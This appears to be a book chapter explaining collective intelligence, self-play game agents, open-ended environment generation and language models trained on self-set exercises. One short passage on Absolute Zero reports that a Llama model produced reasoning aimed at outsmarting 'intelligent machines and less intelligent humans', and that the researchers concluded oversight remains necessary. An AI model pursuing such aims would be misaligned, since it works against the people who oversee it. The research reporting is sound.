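Some groups need no pheromone or links, only a way to count votes. In 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet worked out how reliable a majority is when each voter chooses between a right and a wrong answer. He assumed that voters make their mistakes independently and that each is right with the same probability *p*. For an odd number of voters *n*, the probability that the majority is right is

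P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where *k* runs from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*. With eleven voters, each right 60% of the time, this means adding up the chances that exactly six are right, exactly seven, and so on up to eleven. The total is about 75%.

| Number of voters | Majority right if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 40% of the time |
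|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

As the group grows, the first figure approaches 100% and the second approaches zero. A large crowd is therefore worse than one person on a question that most people get wrong, such as one whose obvious answer is mistaken.

Independence is the assumption that real groups most often violate. People read the same newspapers, and doctors may have learned from the same textbook. The correlation *r* between two voters' errors is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the voters are always right or wrong together. When every pair has the same correlation, *n* voters count as about

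n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. So 10,000 voters with a correlation of 0.1 count as 10,000/1,000.9, or about ten. Adding another million hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1/*r*.

The formula comes from the variance, a measure of how widely estimates scatter. If individual guesses have variance σ², the average of *n* independent guesses has variance σ²/*n*. If each pair of guesses has errors with correlation *r*, averaging cannot cancel the error they share, and the variance becomes σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. Setting this equal to σ²/*m*, the variance for *m* independent guesses, and solving for *m* gives the formula.

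The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide for majority votes. Suppose 10,000 voters, each right 60% of the time, all copy one newspaper on a tenth of questions and judge independently on the rest. Their errors have a correlation of 0.1, yet the majority is right about 96% of the time, far more often than a majority of ten independent voters would be. A weaker influence on every question can reduce the majority's accuracy more than complete copying on a few.

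Copies of one AI model are the extreme case, because their identical training leaves them with the same gaps in knowledge and they tend to make the same mistakes. A language model picks its words partly at random, so its copies may still give different answers, and a vote can remove occasional slips. But suppose a model leans toward the right answer on 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions and toward the wrong one on the other 30%. As the number of copies grows, the majority's score approaches 70%. On the other 30% of questions, extra copies make a wrong majority more likely, as in Condorcet's reversed case. Different models would do better if they made different mistakes, which is a central issue for the teams of language-model agents that researchers have tested since 2023.

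### A general factor in human groups

People in groups can also talk, divide up the work and change each other's minds. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, asked whether some groups are better than others at almost everything. Individuals who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Factor analysis, a statistical technique, can summarize this pattern as a single score for each person. That score usually accounts for 30 to 50% of the variation in test results.

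The researchers randomly assigned 699 people to groups. In the first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments and negotiation, and then played checkers against a computer. In the second, 152 groups of two to five people did a broader set of tasks and then an architectural design exercise. One factor, which the researchers called *c*, accounted for 43% of the variation between groups in the first study and 44% in the second, compared with 18% and 20% for the next factor.

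In the first study, *c* correlated 0.52 with success at checkers, while the members' average intelligence correlated only 0.18, too weak to distinguish from chance in 40 groups. Across both studies, *c* was higher in groups whose members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26). It was lower when a few people did most of the talking (−0.41, in the groups that wore devices to record who spoke). Groups with more women also scored higher, largely because women did better on the eyes test.

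Across both studies, *c* had a correlation of 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and 0.19 with that of the cleverest member. These correlations are not very far below the 0.26 for reading emotions, so they don't show that individual intelligence hardly matters to a group.

Later work challenged the finding more directly. Bates and Gupta (2017), in *Smart Groups of Smart People*, ran three studies with 312 people and found that individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. They found no benefit from having more women or from taking turns. Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalyzed earlier data and questioned whether a general factor existed. However, Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), including Woolley, combined data on more than 1,300 groups from 22 studies in *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human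 Groups* and again found a general factor. How well a group worked together predicted this factor better than its members' skills did. The larger data set makes some general factor likely, but how much of it comes from individual ability remains disputed.

Even if *c* is real, it does not measure the gain that Condorcet calculated. A group with a high score does better than other groups on many tasks, but it may not do better than its own best member working alone. The members were also people, who could understand a moral dilemma or a shopping plan before they met. The studies are therefore better evidence about how to organize general minds than about how to make one from narrow parts.

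### Where the problem comes from

People had to supply the question for a vote and the network for the artificial ants to search. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, argue that general intelligence starts earlier, with forming or identifying the problem. They criticize definitions like Legg and Hutter's for taking the agent, its goals and its environment as given. They propose instead that all three take shape gradually as the parts of a network interact. They admit that this concept "can never be spoken of clearly", which makes it hard to test. Their objection is stronger than their alternative, because neither Condorcet's arithmetic nor the pheromone rule produces new questions.

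Generality can nevertheless come from parts that lack it, since a human brain consists of billions of cells that individually understand nothing. At the workshop that Millhouse and colleagues describe, the neuroscience entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins proposed that the brain relies partly on a kind of voting. Many small columns of cells in the cortex would each build a model of an object from their own input, such as the touch of one fingertip, and vote to settle disagreements. Because their inputs differ, their errors would be less correlated than those of identical copies. Hawkins did not know how such a system could reason about abstract questions, such as whether a voting law is fair, though he suspected that it reuses the same machinery.

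## From self-play at Go to agents trained in generated worlds, 2016 to 2026

Unlike votes and pheromone trails, self-play supplies new problems to work on, though in a limited way. Two decades after its success in backgammon, it produced much stronger results in Go, where two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory.

AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. It had learned first by imitating human experts' moves and then by playing itself. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) announced a successor that learned from self-play alone. They wanted programs that could reach superhuman performance "with no human input", because human knowledge can be expensive, unreliable or unavailable.

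### How AlphaGo Zero learned

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a neural network that takes a board position and outputs a probability *p* for each move and a forecast *v* of the result, from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win). Its weights start out random, so neither output is useful at first.

A tree search then improves on the network's suggestions by looking ahead. Each simulation follows a line of possible moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated. At every step along the way, it takes the move with the highest value of

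Q + k × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Here *Q* is the average forecast for the positions the search has reached through that move, *P* is the probability the network gave the move, and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it. The total counts the visits to all moves from the same position, and the constant *k* controls how much the search explores. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search adds the forecast to the averages of all the moves that led there.

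Suppose *k* is 1 and the search has made 100 visits. Move A has a probability of 0.6, 79 visits and an average forecast of 0.20, so it scores 0.20 + 0.6 × 10/80 = 0.275. Move B has a probability of 0.2, 4 visits and an average forecast of 0.10, so it scores 0.10 + 0.2 × 10/5 = 0.50. The next simulation tries B, although A has the higher average so far. If B turns out badly, its average falls and the search goes back to A.

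After 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds, the program chooses its move according to how often the search visited each one. The shares of visits, written π, usually favor much stronger moves than the network's own probabilities do. The program plays both sides this way until the game ends and the rules determine the result *z*, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

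l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² penalizes wrong forecasts. If the network forecast 0.2 for a player who won, this term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The term −πᵀ log p sums −π log p over all moves and is smallest when the network's probabilities match each move's share of the search's visits. If the search split its visits 70 to 30 between two moves that the network rated equally, this term is 0.69, and matching the split would lower it to 0.61. The term c‖θ‖² keeps the weights small so that the network does not fit the quirks of particular games.

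A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better targets. Training on the actual result of each game keeps the network and the search from merely agreeing with each other, a danger Samuel had noticed in checkers and countered with a fixed term for the advantage in pieces. Each new version of the network also had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the best earlier version before it was used to generate training games.

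After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. It played on one machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while the older program used 48. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat Lee Sedol. A 200-point lead on this scale means winning about 75% of games. Without search, the larger network's rating was 3,055, so looking ahead during play accounted for much of the program's strength.

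Silver and colleagues also trained the same kind of network to imitate human experts. This network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered common human opening sequences in the corners of the board and later preferred previously unknown variations. It was slow to learn about ladders, long capturing sequences that are among the first things human beginners learn.

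### One method and three networks

AlphaZero, the next version, dropped the features that suited only Go. It no longer assumed that rotating or reflecting the board leaves the game unchanged, and it allowed for draws. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues applied it to all three games with almost the same settings. Shogi is a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. For each game, 5,000 TPUs generated self-play games and 16 newer TPUs trained the network.

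| Game | Training time | Opponent | AlphaZero's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo | Won 91.2% of games |
| Go | 13 days | An earlier AlphaGo Zero | Won 61% of games |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs whose designers had built in extensive knowledge of the games. Stockfish examined about 60 million positions per second and AlphaZero only 60,000, but AlphaZero's network directed its search to more promising positions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), an earlier account of the work, reports that training took 44 million games of chess and 24 million of shogi.

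The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first to show that a game-playing program can be both general and strong. The method was both, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and each network was as narrow as TD-Gammon. The chess network chose among 4,672 possible moves and the shogi network among 11,259, so neither could produce a move in the other's game.

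The method also needed exact rules, which the search used to work out the position after each move. It needed games that could be lost and restarted without consequence, because training took tens of millions of them. And it needed a clear winner to learn from. A lease negotiation has none of these features. The landlord's replies follow no known rules, the negotiation happens once, and the two parties may disagree about who did better.

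### Clune's proposal to generate the problems too

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist then at Uber's AI laboratory, thought that self-play in a fixed world could not produce general intelligence. In *AI-GAs* (2019), he pointed out that no amount of practice at Go will produce a program that can drive or write poetry. He proposed AI-generating algorithms, which would learn nearly everything that researchers were designing by hand.

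The proposal has three parts. An algorithm would search for good architectures, meaning ways of connecting the units of a neural network. It would also learn how to learn (meta-learning). For example, a network with a memory can practice on many tasks until it can adapt to a new one using what it remembers, without changing its weights. Finally, the algorithm would generate the environments in which the system learns and the rewards in each. Clune considered this last part the hardest and least studied.

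Clune drew one of his arguments from the history of computer vision. Researchers had spent decades designing detectors for edges and textures, but from about 2012 networks that learned everything from examples did better. He also pointed to evolution, a simple process that had already produced human intelligence. He acknowledged that evolution had used an unfathomable amount of computation, so its success shows that such a process can work, but not that anyone could supply enough computation to repeat it.

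Clune thought that choosing environments by how much they raised the learner's measured intelligence would fail. Borrowing an example from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, he imagined breeding bacteria for their performance on IQ tests. They would all score zero, so the breeder could not use the scores to choose which ones to keep. A measure can also mislead. Rewarding engineers for heating food faster would not have led them to the microwave oven, which came out of work on radar.

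### POET's obstacle courses

Clune had already helped build a small system that generated its own problems. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, by Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), describes a simulated two-legged walker that has to cross obstacle courses with stumps, gaps, stairs and rough ground. A few numbers, such as stump height and gap width, describe each course. POET starts with one untrained walker on flat ground and trains a separate walker for each course it adds.

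POET creates a new course by taking one whose walker already scores at least 200 and making small random changes to the numbers that define it. It keeps the new course only if a walker scores between 50 and 300 on it before any further training, because a lower score suggests the course is too hard to learn from and a higher score suggests it is too easy. POET gives priority to courses that differ most from earlier ones, and once it has 20 courses, it removes the oldest to make room.

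POET also regularly tries the walkers on one another's courses and replaces a course's walker when another does better there. In one run, the walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along without standing up fully. POET added a course with small stumps and gave it a copy of this walker, which kept stumbling until it learned to stand and jump. POET then moved the improved walker back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349, compared with 309 for the original walker after the same amount of training. Across three runs, POET found a better walker for the course in about half of some 57,000 rounds of these tests.

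Wang and colleagues tested whether this roundabout process was necessary. When they trained walkers from scratch on three of POET's difficult courses, the best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, far below the 230 that counted as solving a course. Walkers lost 100 points for falling, so they had learned to stop in front of the obstacles. Training on a series of courses that gradually became more like the target often worked for the easier targets but not the harder ones. Without transfers between courses, POET solved none in the hardest category.

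These comparisons somewhat favor POET, because Wang and colleagues chose the target courses from those POET had already solved. POET can't guarantee that it will solve a course someone else picks. Still, POET did so much worse without transfers that practice on unexpected courses does seem to be useful.

A run took about ten days on 256 processor cores. It could not have kept producing harder courses forever, because the description of a course limited the height of stumps and the width of gaps. The walker's body was also fixed, and even an unlimited supply of such courses would have taught it only to walk and jump.

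### A definition of open-endedness

Researchers call a process like the one POET aimed at open-ended, but for a long time they disagreed about what the term required. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define it in terms of an observer who watches a system's outputs and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting output *T* after seeing the first *t* outputs, and let E stand for the average over chance. The system is open-ended if it meets two conditions:

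- Novelty: for every *t* and every later *T*, there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Someone who has seen ten of POET's courses might predict the twentieth with an error of 3 and the fiftieth with an error of 8. That increase in error is novelty. If she waits until she has seen forty courses, her error for the fiftieth might fall to 4, and that decrease is learnability.

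Static on a television isn't open-ended because its statistics soon become familiar, and after that nothing about it is new. Schmidhuber's curious learner lost interest in coin flips for the same reason. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated random patterns always shows something new, but it isn't open-ended either, because the earlier patterns don't help to predict the later ones. Whether something is open-ended also depends on the observer. A series of new aircraft designs could be open-ended for an engineering student, incomprehensible to a mouse and entirely predictable to an alien with much better engineering.

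Hughes and colleagues consider AlphaGo narrow but open-ended, because its play kept surprising experts who could still learn from it. They consider language models trained on a fixed collection of text broad but not open-ended, because an observer who learned the whole collection would eventually find nothing new. No one can watch a system forever, so in practice they say how long it stays open-ended. The definition helps distinguish endless variety from noise, but it doesn't measure whether the outputs are useful, which depends on what the observer chooses to predict.

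### XLand and AdA

DeepMind took generated environments much further than obstacle courses. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes XLand, a simulator that generates three-dimensional worlds and multiplayer games. DeepMind trained successive generations of agents by reinforcement learning, and each new generation learned partly by imitating the best agent of the previous one. To reward breadth, the researchers looked at how scores were distributed across many tasks, since a high average can hide complete failure at some of them. The final agents failed completely at only a small percentage of the tasks DeepMind had kept out of training, and those tasks were impossible for people too.

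The next agent, AdA, trained in a second version of XLand with 25 billion possible task variants. According to Hughes and colleagues, training prioritized the variants from which the agent could learn most at the time. POET similarly excluded courses that were too easy or too hard, but AdA was a single agent that had to cope with all the tasks.

AdA combined generated tasks with the meta-learning that Clune had recommended. Suppose a task rewards the player for bringing two particular objects together, without revealing which two. A good learner would try different pairs in its first attempt, remember what happened and go straight to the right pair later. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) compared AdA with people on 30 tasks that researchers had written by hand and kept out of training. Both improved with repeated attempts, and AdA improved at least as steeply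 as the people on most tasks. AdA also improved with more attempts on over 80% of a larger set of test tasks.

This is real transfer of a kind that AlphaZero never showed. But the 30 test tasks took place in the same simulator as the training, so they were new combinations of familiar elements. Even 25 billion task variants may cover only a small part of what people do, and AdA had no way to learn chess or read a lease. Larger agents and more tasks extended its range, but its behavior became less surprising after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited variety of the tasks and the size of the network.

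### How text brought breadth

Meanwhile, training on human text had produced systems with much broader abilities. Hughes and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, attribute the surge in AI's general capabilities mainly to training on internet-scale data.

Suppose a training text reads "The tenant must give thirty days' notice", and a language model gives the last word a probability of 25%. Its loss for that word is −log 0.25, or about 1.39, and would fall to 0.69 if the probability rose to 50%. The same kind of loss trained AlphaGo Zero's move probabilities, but there the targets came from search instead of from text that people wrote. Unlike AlphaZero, which needed a separate network for each game, a language model learns every subject in one network.

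Training on text avoided the part of Clune's proposal that he considered hardest, an algorithm that generates learning environments. Developers instead used text that billions of people had written for their own purposes. Clune was right that learned systems would beat hand-built ones, but people still designed the architecture and supplied the data. This history does not prove that self-play could never have produced broad abilities. No one had tried it in a world as varied as the subjects people write about, and it is hard to see how anyone could have built one.

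Silver and colleagues warned in their work on Go that human data can put a ceiling on performance. It can also leave gaps in what a model learns, as an experiment with the board game Othello suggests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model trained on randomly generated games developed a consistent internal representation of the board, whereas one trained on games from human championships did not. A likely reason is that champions avoid most of the positions the rules allow, so a model can predict their moves fairly well without working out all the rules. The same may happen with any subject in which people write mainly about the usual cases.

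### Voyager and goals in Minecraft

The next systems used a text-trained model to decide what to practice. Minecraft suits this approach because it has no fixed goal, and players gather materials and build whatever they like. *Voyager* (2023) describes a language-model agent that plays the game under a standing instruction, which the survey *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023) quotes as "discovering as many diverse things as possible".

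The model proposes a task suited to the agent's current situation, then writes a short program to carry it out. If the agent has wood but no tools, a sensible task would be to make a pickaxe. The program runs in the game, and the model uses any error messages and the state of the game to correct it. The model then checks whether the task has succeeded. If it has, the model adds the program to a library so that later programs can reuse it.

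Hughes and colleagues note that Voyager's language model did not change as the agent played Minecraft. The agent improved because its library of programs grew. It worked its way up the game's tech tree, the sequence in which simple tools make better ones possible, but its library would be of little use in another game.

Schmidhuber needed a formula for what was worth exploring, and POET needed a range of acceptable scores. Voyager relied instead on a model that had learned from human writing what people find interesting and which steps usually come before others. It probably also benefited from the many Minecraft guides online. Its success is therefore weaker evidence that self-directed learning produces broad ability than that training on text makes self-directed learning easier. Voyager's designers also chose its standing goal, and the same model set the tasks and judged whether the agent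 had completed them.

### Worlds learned from video

Minecraft and XLand both depend on people to program the world. A learned world simulator is instead trained on video. It takes the images so far and an action, such as turning left, and predicts the next image. Repeating this produces a world that an agent can move through. Hughes and colleagues suggested combining such simulators with learned rewards to create far more tasks than people could program.

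DeepMind has tried something close to this. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that can hold a conversation and pursue goals in many different three-dimensional games. It is built on Gemini, Google's family of text-trained models, so it did not have to learn language and common sense from the games. The agent could also act in unfamiliar photorealistic worlds generated by Genie 3, a learned simulator. The agent improved further in those worlds using only its own experience, while Gemini set tasks and scored its attempts.

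SIMA 2 transfers its skills more widely than AdA, both between games and into generated worlds. But these worlds are still virtual, and *SIMA 2* presents robots as a future application. The agent also has a short memory, because it has to respond quickly and can consider only a limited amount of its past at once. This would be a serious handicap in a day-long job.

Learned simulators also lack the exact rules that AlphaZero relied on. *Agentic Large Language Models* warns that a model captures the structure of a world only as far as its training data requires. If the videos rarely show a glass falling off a table, the simulator may get the result wrong. An agent could then learn to handle glasses in a way that would fail in a real kitchen, and more practice in the same simulator would reinforce the mistake.

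### Worlds written as code

Language models can now write programs, which give environments exact rules again. In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a single model writes complete training environments as Python programs and then learns to solve them. Each program defines what happens after every action and scores the result. POET could only adjust the numbers describing an obstacle course, but a program can in principle describe any environment a computer can simulate.

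The difficulty was rewarding the model for writing useful environments. The model writes a hint for each environment, such as part of the solution. The reward is the model's score with the hint minus its score without it. If the model succeeds 80% of the time with the hint and 30% without it, the reward is 0.5. An impossible environment earns nothing because the model fails either way, and a trivial one earns nothing because the model doesn't need the hint. This serves much the same purpose as POET's range of 50 to 300, but adjusts to what the model can currently do.

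On eight tests of mathematics, science, code and reasoning that were not part of the training, a 30-billion-parameter model trained with SPADE scored an average of 5.3 points higher than the best alternative trained on a fixed set of environments. Training on tool use raised scores on two tests of that skill by 5.7 and 13.9 points. The gains extended beyond the generated tasks. XLand's agents had not shown such transfer, but the model used with SPADE already had broad abilities before this training began.

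Liu and colleagues also found that the model needed outside material to write good environments. Giving it documents from a large collection of the kind used to train language models was one of the most important components of its success. A model working only from what it already knows has trouble setting itself problems beyond that knowledge and may reinforce its own errors. Much of the variety in SPADE's environments therefore still came from human writing.

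## Language models that set and mark their own exercises, 2022 to 2026

SPADE belongs to a line of work that began more simply, with people setting the exercises and a language model learning from its own successful answers. In 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner). The model gets a question with a known answer and writes out its reasoning before answering. If its answer is right, the reasoning goes into a training set. If it is wrong, the model tries again with the right answer as a hint. Training on the collected reasoning produces a somewhat better model, which is used in the next round.

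STaR checks only the final answer, so bad reasoning goes into the training set whenever the answer happens to be right. On a question with five options, a model that guesses will be right a fifth of the time. STaR also discards wrong answers without teaching the model to avoid them.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek took the idea much further with DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first training it on worked solutions. For each problem, the model makes a group of attempts, and a program checks each answer and gives it a reward, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training method then calculates an advantage for each attempt:

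advantage = (reward − the group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight attempts are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

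According to *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's fuller model, R1, was the first model with downloadable weights to match OpenAI's reasoning model o1. But people still had to collect the problems and correct answers. The next step was to have the model write the exercises too.

### Absolute Zero

Zhao and colleagues built a system in which one model proposes programming exercises and solves them, while a Python interpreter does the marking. The model writes a short program and an input, and the interpreter runs the program to get the output. A program might double a number and add 3, so an input of 5 gives 13. The system can turn this into three kinds of exercise:

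- Deduction: given the program and the input 5, predict the output.
- Abduction: given the program and the output 13, find an input that produces it. Any input that works counts as correct.
- Induction: given a short description and half of a set of inputs and outputs, write a program that also works on the other half.

The system accepts a program only if it runs without errors, gives the same output when run twice, and does not use software packages that could damage the computer. The system stores accepted exercises. When the model proposes deduction and abduction exercises, its prompt includes a few stored ones and an instruction to write something different.

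The proposer's reward depends on how often the same model, acting as solver, gets the exercise right. If the solver always fails or always succeeds, the reward is zero. Otherwise it is one minus the success rate, so the reward is 0.75 for an exercise that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts and 0.25 for one that it gets right in six. Zhao and colleagues describe this as favoring moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest reward, 0.875 in the case of eight attempts, to exercises that the solver gets right only once.

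The loop started from a single program that returns its input unchanged, but could have started without it. The "zero data" in the paper's full title refers only to this stage of training. The models had already learned from a lot of human text and code.

The main experiments used versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion adjustable weights. Qwen2.5 is a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The table gives average scores on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks. The overall score is the mean of those two averages.

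| Model | Problems supplied by people in the final training | Code | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, the starting model | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| The same model after Absolute Zero | None | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| CodeR1 | 12,000 in coding | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 in mathematics | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |

The gain of 15.2 points in mathematics is surprising because every exercise was about code. A model that started from the general version of Qwen2.5-7B gained 10.9 points. Six models trained on coding problems that people had collected gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics.

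That comparison exaggerates the difference. Four of the six started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already followed instructions and scored 37.0 in mathematics, so they had less room to improve. The two that started from the same coding model as Absolute Zero gained 3.6 and 4.6 points. Absolute Zero still gained much more, but it finished only about two points above the Instruct model. Some of its gain may have come from learning to answer questions properly, which the Instruct model could already do.

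Larger models benefited more. Overall scores rose by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion weights, 10.2 for one with 7 billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model from Meta, gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from a method that used mathematics problems supplied by people. The Llama model also produced worrying reasoning, including an aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues concluded that such systems still need oversight even though people no longer write the exercises.

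Learning to propose better exercises seems to have helped only a little. When Zhao and colleagues trained the general 7-billion-parameter model only to solve exercises, and had it propose new ones without training it to do so, its overall score fell from 46.8 to 45.4. Not showing it past exercises lowered the score more, to 43.8. Most of the benefit seems to have come from plenty of varied, checkable practice.

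R-Zero, another system from 2025, did not use an interpreter. One copy of a model, the Challenger, writes mathematics questions, and another, the Solver, answers each one several times. The most common answer counts as correct. If *s* is the share of attempts that give this answer, the Challenger's main reward is the smaller of *s* and 1 − *s*, so it is highest when half the attempts agree. If six of ten agree, the reward is 0.4. The Solver then trains on the questions and earns a reward for giving the majority's answer. R-Zero also improved its models at first, but it was more exposed to the problems described below because it had no outside check on the answers.

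### Whether the training adds ability

A model that gets better at a test may have learned to solve new problems, or may have become more reliable at problems it could sometimes solve already. To tell these apart, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* tries. If each try on a problem succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

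1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try will almost certainly fail a test that allows one attempt. Over 256 tries, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. The model could already produce the solution, but someone would have to pick it out from about 250 wrong ones.

Training can raise pass@1, the chance of solving a problem in one try, while lowering pass@256, the chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. Suppose a model has a 1% chance per try on each of two problems, and training raises the first to 80% but lowers the second to zero. Its average pass@1 rises from 1% to 40%, but its average pass@256 falls from 92% to 50% because it can no longer solve the second problem.

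Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), some of whom had also worked on Absolute Zero, found this pattern in practice in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after training by verifiable reward, using problems in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one try or a few, but the original models overtook them as the number of tries grew. With 32-billion-weight models, the original solved about 9% more of the problems in a mathematics benchmark called Minerva when each had 128 tries. In a separate experiment, the share of training problems solved in one try (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 tries (pass@256) steadily fell.

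With so many tries, a model might reach some right answers by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The original model had answered 25 of these correctly at least once, and for 24 of them at least one solution was properly reasoned. For the trained model, the figure was 23 out of 25. Luck is also unlikely to explain the coding results, since a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

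Yue and colleagues concluded that current training by reward makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, but does not give it new ways of reasoning. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, raised the score however many tries the model was allowed, so an outside teacher could provide something that practice had not. They tested models trained on problems that people had collected, so their results apply only indirectly to self-set exercises. However, a model that writes its own problems has, if anything, less outside material to learn from.

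Cheng, Hao and colleagues later argued in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) that the answer depends on the subject. They assembled GURU, a set of 92,000 checkable problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and table reading. Simulation meant predicting what a program would do, much like Absolute Zero's exercises. Models improved at mathematics, code and science even when they trained on one of the other subjects, but they improved at logic, simulation and table reading mainly when they trained on those subjects.

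A likely explanation is that the base models had seen a lot of mathematics, code and science in their original training, so practice in almost anything could bring that knowledge out. Absolute Zero's transfer from code to mathematics fits this pattern, so it is weaker evidence of general learning than it first appears. Transfer could also be negative. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model only on harder mathematics problems, it did better at mathematics than one trained on a full mix, but it scored 73.1% instead of 82.3% on an easy coding test.

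Their clearest evidence for new ability came from zebra puzzles, in which a solver uses a list of clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house. The puzzles were computer-generated and probably rare in the original training data. Both the 7-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter models trained on GURU solved puzzles that their base models had not solved even with many tries. On AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, the smaller base model caught up with its trained version at 64 tries, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. The larger base model did not catch up in the range tested.

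Cheng and colleagues also found that pass@k depended on how randomly the model chose its words. Training makes a model's answers more alike, and adding randomness restores some of the variety. When Yue and colleagues adjusted for this, the trained model improved a little but still did worse than the original when both had many tries. Pass@k is therefore a useful estimate of which problems a model can solve, but the estimate changes with the amount of randomness.

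In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026), Cai, Fang and colleagues addressed the problems that a model never solves. They pointed out that when every attempt at a problem fails, every advantage is zero, as in the calculation above. The problems that most need a new idea therefore have no effect on training.

Cai and colleagues' method sorts problems by how many tries the model needs, up to 256. A teacher model writes worked solutions for ten problems that the model solves only after more than 32 tries and ten that are slightly too hard for it. The model trains on these 20 solutions before returning to training by reward. Repeating the process three times on each of five models raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the original models, while ordinary training by reward lowered it by 0.5 points.

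Counting each model separately, the original models had left 538 test problems unsolved after 256 tries. The new training made 226 of them solvable, but about 38 that had been solvable no longer were, which left 350 unsolved. This is good evidence that training can extend what a model can do. It isn't evidence for a closed loop, because the crucial solutions came from a teacher, but it is encouraging that so few were needed.

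*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines how short training by reward changed a small model with 1.5 billion weights. The method breaks the model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to something recognizable, such as the start of a new step. Training mostly strengthened features for arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the layout of answers. Features for the problem's content, such as its objects and units, weakened or changed less.

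Du and colleagues then strengthened the same features in the original model without any training. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the trained model's 17.5%. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less. Much of the early improvement had therefore come from putting answers in a form the marking program could read.

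Du and colleagues also found 29 GSM8K problems that a related model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 tries at each. These were grade-school problems and the model was small, so the result may not apply to hard problems or larger models. However, after 2,000 further training steps, accuracy with format ignored rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which they regard as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning.

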